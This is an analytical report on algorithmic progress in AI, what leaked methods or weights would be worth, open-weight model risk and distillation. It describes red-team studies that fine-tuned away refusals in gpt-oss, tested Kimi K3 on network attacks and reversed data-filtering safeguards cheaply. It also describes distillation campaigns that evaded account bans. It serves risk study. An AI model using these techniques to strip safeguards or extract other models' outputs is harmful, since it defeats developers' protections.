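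The figure of 10^26 is surprisingly low. In early 2024, Ho and colleagues assumed that training a frontier model took 10^25 operations. If that was roughly true of Anthropic, its training runs grew less than tenfold in at least two years, whereas the fivefold yearly growth in the worked example would have made them at least 25 times larger. Its models still improved greatly, so methods must have contributed more than the example assumed. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure was for the whole industry.

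Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, that gap equals about sixteen months of progress at the frontier.

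The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad indexes of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. So loss can show only how far ahead a company is in pretraining, not how far ahead its methods are overall.

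### What a leak would be worth at these rates

The faster methods improve, the more compute a developer needs to make up for not having the new ones. The table shows how long better methods alone would take to offset a tenfold shortage of compute, using the formula from the worked example.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain from methods | Time to offset a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
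| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8–5.3) | 2.2 years (1.4–3.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, ablations | Loss, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 3.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 2.0 years (1.2–5.4) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× (1–50) | 1.3 years (0.6 to never) |

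By the central estimates, a one-year lead in methods is equivalent to having two to six times the compute. If it is six times, stolen methods would save the follower in the worked example a little over six months instead of five. The effect is greater for a follower that cannot buy more chips. If it had the leader's methods and its own research kept pace, it would reach the leader's present level in 1.3 years instead of 2.1, so export controls would still slow it down, but for a shorter time.

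These rates probably overstate what a thief would gain, because they come largely from published methods. The 2024 estimate is based on about 200 published papers, the ablations and the data experiment tested only public techniques, and both of the big changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified are public. A competent rival already has these methods, so a leak would add only the difference between the leader's private recipe and the best public one. None of the estimates measures that difference. Even on the 2025 capability scale, which does include closed models, any gain that training compute cannot explain counts as better methods, whether it comes from a secret technique, a published one or a better collection of text.

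Estimates of progress can depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Compared with LSTMs, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage. A rival that already builds transformers would therefore get a one-time doubling of efficiency from stealing the design.

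How well a method transfers between developers is also uncertain. The overlap between techniques in the ablation study suggests that a stolen technique will help a developer less if it already uses similar ones. A method's value also depends partly on skill in using it. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with one older optimiser beyond a certain batch size. Other researchers have since made that optimiser perform almost as well as the modern one by choosing the right settings. The field took years to learn how to scale transformers well. A thief who learns which technique a developer uses, but not the settings, may gain little from it.

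The largest omission from the training estimates is the compute that developers use to find methods. All of the estimates count the operations in a final run and leave out the failed runs and small trials that came before it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research but credits algorithms with most of the progress. The two claims are consistent if developers need many chips to discover which algorithms work. In that case a leaked method is worth more than its efficiency gain, because the thief also skips the search. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate their compute, and includes a first snapshot of its own. Similar figures from several companies would make it possible to estimate how much of the compute used to develop a method a leak saves.

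## Experiments: what downloadable weights and cheap added methods each contribute to danger

Effective compute gives a rough idea of a model's overall capability, but it cannot show whether someone could use the model to cause severe harm. That depends on the model's particular abilities, its safeguards and the person using it. Several teams have tested the potential for harm more directly, mostly with models that anyone can download.

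### Training a released model to be dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking.

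The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On a test that requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, and the retrained model scored higher than human experts. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built a training set for that skill.

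The main comparison was between the retrained gpt-oss and o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of the time, with its refusals removed. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained gpt-oss was generally a little better than the best Chinese open-weight models.

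Hacking practice on 264 puzzles from security competitions raised the model's score on harder puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, both the trained model and o3 failed every task unless the researchers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the biology gains came mostly from removing refusals and from better web browsing, neither of which helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it failed them for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

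The test also comes closest to an experiment on leaked methods, because the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques, which an ordinary attacker would not have. Combining public weights with a frontier developer's private methods increased danger only modestly. But OpenAI had already used much the same techniques to build gpt-oss, so the weights probably already included most of their benefit. Applying them to a model from a less advanced developer might have added much more.

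OpenAI wanted to release the model, and the test supported that decision. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the danger because their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach a severe level of danger without any one of them standing out.

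### What newer downloads can do

Downloadable models have become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. They had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

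The network was an easy target, with no active defenders and a deliberately planted way in. Kimi K3 did worse on a test of building exploits for real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

An attacker with a downloaded model would also need little money. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run on the same network cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither got as far as Kimi K3 later did. AISI did not try to improve the models with special techniques, so it thinks the tests slightly underestimate their abilities.

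The attacker also would not always have to remove safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Security professionals build exploits as part of their ordinary work, so it is hard to train a model to refuse such tasks.

### Weights that never learned the hazardous material

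Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor or recall them, and users can easily undo its refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried removing hazardous text from the training data so that the model doesn't learn the information in the first place.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. The stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents. A gentler version had a second program recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. On hard-to-guess questions about the removed subjects, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and in one format they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated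 subjects did not drop.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Previous safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps.

That is a big improvement, but the attack was cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run costs about $50 and conclude that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues say their models still resisted at the end of the run, so a full reversal may cost more. The attacker would also need suitable training text and some machine learning skill.

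O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model given a passage containing the answer could use it almost as well as an ordinary model. A different safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of hazardous material, blocked this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was trained further and then given the passage. The researchers note that a model adds less for someone who can find the right passage, since that person could simply read it. This applies more to a single fact than to a long project that draws on hundreds of papers.

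Filtering might work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous subjects and training models of up to 1.8 billion weights. When they filtered out individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Both effects grew with model size.

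In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model against medical text during pretraining, in addition to filtering. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone.

These models are small, and medicine is a stand-in for weapons knowledge. gpt-oss is a more realistic case, but its result is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. The two findings don't conflict, because halving the data is very different from removing it. But a developer who wants a model that is good at biology will be reluctant to remove all the biology data.

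Specialised biology models, which small groups can afford to train, are a harder case. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights with and without proteins from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and about as good on other proteins. Training them on the viral proteins restored the lost ability, and cost only $47 to $79 in rented chips even for the largest model. For such models, control over the hazardous data may matter at least as much as control over the weights, since someone with the data can restore the ability in a downloaded model at little cost.

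### Methods that improve a finished model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also improve it with general methods that have nothing to do with weapons. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much such methods add. For each method, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on the same test. If a method makes a model as good as one trained with five times the compute, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

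"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviewed published results for methods such as teaching a model to use a calculator or search engine, or having it attempt a problem many times and pick the best answer. Most of the methods improved performance by as much as training the model with more than 5 times the compute would have, and some by as much as more than 20 times the compute. The one-time cost of adding a method was usually less than 1% of the cost of pretraining.

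| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose one | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
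| Training on a stronger model's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

The last row shows why a single number can mislead, because extra pretraining tends to help with nearly every task. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any individual estimate. They also did not know how far the gains add up when a developer combines several methods.

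Developers now build many of these methods into their models before release, so others have less to add. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested AI agents on machine learning engineering and found that hand-designed scaffolding, such as separate planning and working agents, helped strong models little and often made them perform worse. The paper suggests this is because post-training now teaches the skills that scaffolding used to supply.

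Simple additions can still help on other tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two nearly identical sets of instructions for the same agent, one of which told it to stop and report. Adding this instruction raised average scores in all four setups of a puzzle benchmark and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, but required more computation. It made little difference on command-line tasks. The benefit remained with GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model from 2026.

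Weaker models have more to gain from added methods. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini, which then answered 3,900 test questions far more accurately without retraining. It improved less when it wrote its own scaffold. Someone with a weak downloaded model and ordinary access to a stronger one could therefore get a useful method by asking the stronger model for it, without a leak.

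More post-training also continues to help. *WEFT* (2026) describes a way to train models of 8 to 35 billion weights to use software tools. Practising the same tasks in two additional software environments raised the largest model's scores by an average of 9.7 points on three tests. The number of training examples stayed the same, so the improvement came from more varied practice.

Applying such methods still takes some expertise, though perhaps not for much longer. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asked AI agents to post-train small models on their own. The agents raised one model's score on school mathematics from 20% to about 56%. But no agent came close to the 51% that the developers' own post-training averaged across all the tests, and one of the better agents averaged about 17%. These agents date from around the end of 2025, and today's are much stronger.

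### Why the two routes multiply

How much an added method helps depends on the underlying model. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that took 10^25 operations to train, and someone later publishes a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On tasks where the method works, everyone with the weights now has the equivalent of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Someone who lacks the weights and can run only 10^21 operations gets the equivalent of 5 × 10^21, which is 2,000 times less than the published model took to train. In this example, the method is dangerous only in combination with the weights.

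In the worked example from the theory section, a growing developer's effective compute rises 15-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals ln(5) ÷ ln(15) = 0.59 years, or about seven months, of progress, and a twentyfold gain equals about 13 months. The new method would make an already downloaded model as good on some tasks as a model from several months later, and the developer could do nothing to prevent it. Closed models may improve by as much and so keep their lead, but that lead does little to protect against a pathogen.

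A developer's tests before release can cover only the methods that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers add protections before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers think about all the altered versions others might make, and treat worst-case tests like OpenAI's as necessary before releasing weights.

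### From model ability to human ability

All of these experiments measure what a model can do, but making a biological weapon also requires a person to do laboratory work. On computer-based biology problems, novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026). Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

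Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, without instruction or being told which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

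Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner on average. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

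So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

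Participants used the models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, which is close to the position of someone with stolen weights. Even so, novices using mid-2025 models did not become competent virologists in eight weeks. A real attempt would also have been harder in some ways, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to complete a whole project.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models have improved and the participants used them without specialised software or automated equipment. The participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often beat the novices they were meant to help. Both findings suggest that not knowing what to ask and failing to recognise bad answers held people back as much as the models' limitations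 did. Scaffolding that plans the work and checks each step could remove some of these obstacles without better weights.

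## How quickly rivals catch up, and by which route

Using public release dates and independent test scores, anyone can work out how long a rival took to match the leader. These data cover the whole market, but they are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody controlled what the rivals knew. In the clearest case, OpenAI revealed a little about how it built the first reasoning model, and four months later DeepSeek published a fairly full recipe for one about as good.

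### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives results on the AIME, an exam for the best high school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and the early version of o1 solved 45%. The full version, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%, or 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

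OpenAI said in its announcement that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a chain of thought before answering. The model improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. The announcement leaves out the training problems, how OpenAI scored the model's attempts, the model's size and the amount of compute.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. It gave competitive advantage as one reason, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train on the reasoning. So OpenAI was already protecting the model's output as well as its training methods.

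A rival that read the announcement knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept working with more compute, but it still had to find out how to do it.

### The recipe DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on its training. The paper first describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek built from the base version of V3, which it had released a month earlier. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and it wrote several attempts at each. An attempt earned points for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Nobody showed the model how to reason or marked the intermediate steps.

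DeepSeek turned these points into changes to the weights with group relative policy optimisation, a method it had published in early 2024. The method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (points for this attempt − average points in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn one point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model solves a problem every time or never, all the advantages are zero and it learns nothing from that problem. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%.

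R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages midway. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, and retrained the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 OpenAI released in December 2024.

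The paper also reports that two methods DeepSeek tried did not work well enough at scale. One scored each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through many branching solutions, as chess programs do. Many researchers had guessed that o1 relied on techniques like these, so the paper's readers could skip some expensive experiments.

DeepSeek kept its training code and data to itself.

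### How soon others did the same

Several developers were close behind OpenAI before R1 came out. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released the early version of o1, and Alibaba released one about a week later. Also in November, the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, published its own version of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Moonshot AI described much the same approach for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week as R1.

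The core of the method spread within days of the R1 paper. Researchers at Berkeley spent about $30 on computing to train a model of 3 billion weights to play an arithmetic game, and the model learned to check and correct its own work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began a public project to rebuild the code and data that DeepSeek had withheld.

An arithmetic game is much easier than the AIME, a competition mathematics exam, and matching R1 took a much stronger base model. DeepSeek had published that model's weights too, so anyone with enough chips could combine the recipe with the base model it was designed for. R1 is a real case in which the training method and the weights each made the other more useful.

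### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covers only the training run for V3, the model on which R1 is based, though many news reports took R1 as proof that a company could build a frontier model for that amount. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek states in the report that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes the training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000 in a version of the R1 paper in *Nature*.

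Someone who had read or stolen DeepSeek's complete recipe, and who also had the data, would spend roughly $5.6 million on the training run. That figure excludes what DeepSeek spent finding the recipe, an amount it has not published.

In September 2026, US security agencies called the figure misleading for another reason: it omits the cost of data that they say DeepSeek took from American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no cost estimate of their own.

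The small amount of compute used to train R1 is not by itself evidence of copying. Epoch AI estimates that training the May 2025 version took 4.0 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth as many as GPT-4. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sevenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. R1 was a much better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than this comparison suggests, but its compute use was not wildly out of line with the general trend.

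### How far open-weight models trail

The latest estimate of the lag, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

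The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Nobody had published better weights by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and several other leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind.

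Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks a model can finish about half the time. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks and, for each one, measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. AISI tests hacking skills, and so does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

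| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Broad index; best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index; average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | Tests whose questions anyone can see | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | Tests whose questions are secret or partly secret | 8–10 months |
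| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers train on benchmark questions or very similar tasks. If so, the broad indexes overstate these models' abilities. But part of the extra gap on private tests may come from how the tests are run. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. The first closed model to pass a threshold is also often one that scored high by chance, which makes the lag look longer.

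The sources also disagree on the trend. *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. On AISI's hacking tests, the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

A model can also be less useful than its benchmark scores suggest. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but newer open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business.

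The lag puts a rough limit on how much time a thief gains by stealing weights. If the pattern holds, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best released one within a year, and perhaps within a few months. A thief could gain more time by stealing an unreleased model, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Even a few months can matter a great deal in hacking, where AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. AISI also warned that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

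### Why the lag is so short

At the worked example's growth rates, a 93-day lag corresponds to only about a twofold gap in effective compute. Chinese developers appear to be much further behind than that in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Yet K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 150, with overlapping margins of error.

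K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5. If methods improved three- to sixfold a year, general progress over that time would account for a saving of 1.7 to 2.3 times, leaving a saving of five to seven times unexplained. The estimate may be wrong, since Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative and Kaplan says outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute. Training on benchmark-like tasks could also account for some of the gap. Otherwise, Moonshot either had better methods than OpenAI or had help.

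Published papers are one obvious way for rivals to catch up. Chinese developers learned the transformer, chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning from human feedback by reading about them, and after January 2025 everyone else could read about R1. But publication does not explain how DeepSeek matched o1, because OpenAI had not published its method. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are now, in turn, building products on Chinese open models.

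Independent discovery is the best explanation for some of the reasoning work. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method before o1 existed, and the Allen Institute, DeepSeek and Moonshot all described similar recipes within about two months. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model 69 days after o1, which left little time to start from nothing, so it was probably already working on the problem. Its recipe was also simpler than many people expected, and a simple idea is easier for several teams to find at once.

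But those teams had all seen o1. Once OpenAI had announced that this kind of training kept improving the model, a rival could justify devoting most of its chips to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the general idea was also visible in the product. How much seeing o1 helped is very hard to estimate, because there is no comparable group of developers who did not see it. New staff may also have brought methods with them, and hiring and court records are better evidence of that than release dates.

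The remaining explanation, distillation, fits the numbers fairly well. Davidson and colleagues estimated a roughly tenfold gain from training on a stronger model's explanations, which would more than fill the gap between K2.5 and GPT-5, though their estimate comes from much weaker models.

### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model (the teacher), a developer sends it a large set of prompts, collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. The developer then trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining answers word by word, as it would with any other text.

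The developer trains only on text returned by the owner's servers, so it needs neither the teacher's weights nor its training method. Teaching a model to solve hard problems may take years of research, but once it can, another model can learn directly from the solutions it writes out. The developer still needs a reasonable base model, some chips and ordinary fine-tuning skills.

DeepSeek's R1 paper directly compares training on a stronger model's answers with using the training method itself. DeepSeek put an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights through more than 10,000 steps of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and it scored 47% on the AIME, a mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's answers. For a model of this size, R1's answers improved it more than the method did. DeepSeek thought that surpassing R1 would still require stronger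 base models and more reinforcement learning.

A small number of answers can be enough. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained another Alibaba model on just 1,000 worked examples from a Google reasoning model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, the Alibaba model solved 57% of the AIME problems, more than the early version of o1. The researchers chose the 1,000 examples carefully from a much larger set, and their base model was already good at mathematics.

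Chinese researchers were distilling o1 before R1 came out. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected o1 answers into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on stronger rivals. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then use it repeatedly.

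A teacher model can also help with a rival's own reinforcement learning by writing practice problems or grading the student's attempts. The two routes then combine, because the rival needs a reinforcement learning method and gets the problems or grades for it from the teacher.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks on their models, according to Lawfare. Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected answers from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

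Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of such attacks. It describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread the traffic across large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

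MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million exchanges and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

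DeepSeek accounted for more than 150,000, under 1% of the total. It had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Such requests for reasoning can partly undo a developer's decision to hide the original. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe versions of sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics.

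The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a company gained. The Stanford team's 1,000 examples made a large difference, while 13 million repetitive coding requests might add little after the first few hundred thousand. Anthropic can see the questions and answers, but not the training that followed. It also concludes that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that export controls have failed, which is convenient for Anthropic because it supports those controls. But its logs are direct evidence that the campaigns took place, and it says it traced each one to a company with high confidence, in some cases with help from others in the industry.

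In April, a White House memo made a similar accusation, blaming mainly China-based actors for using proxy accounts and tricking models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory of 8 September, from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account, and said they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

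CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports that the agencies concluded from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was "the critical core" of the companies' model development. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

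To counter distillation, the agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A company that misjudges an account would secretly give worse answers to an honest customer.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said such claims were unfounded and that China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. The *Nature* version of DeepSeek's R1 paper states that any answers from OpenAI's models in V3's training data came incidentally from ordinary web pages.

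Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and AsiaOne's report gives no figures from either side.

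### What release dates cannot separate

The dates cast some doubt on the advisory's claim about R1. Most of the models that it says DeepSeek distilled, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used some of them for the May 2025 update of R1 and for later versions of V3, but only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have been used for the original models. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without examples of another model's reasoning, which is further evidence that the method itself worked, though its base model, V3, may already have been trained on some text from OpenAI's models.

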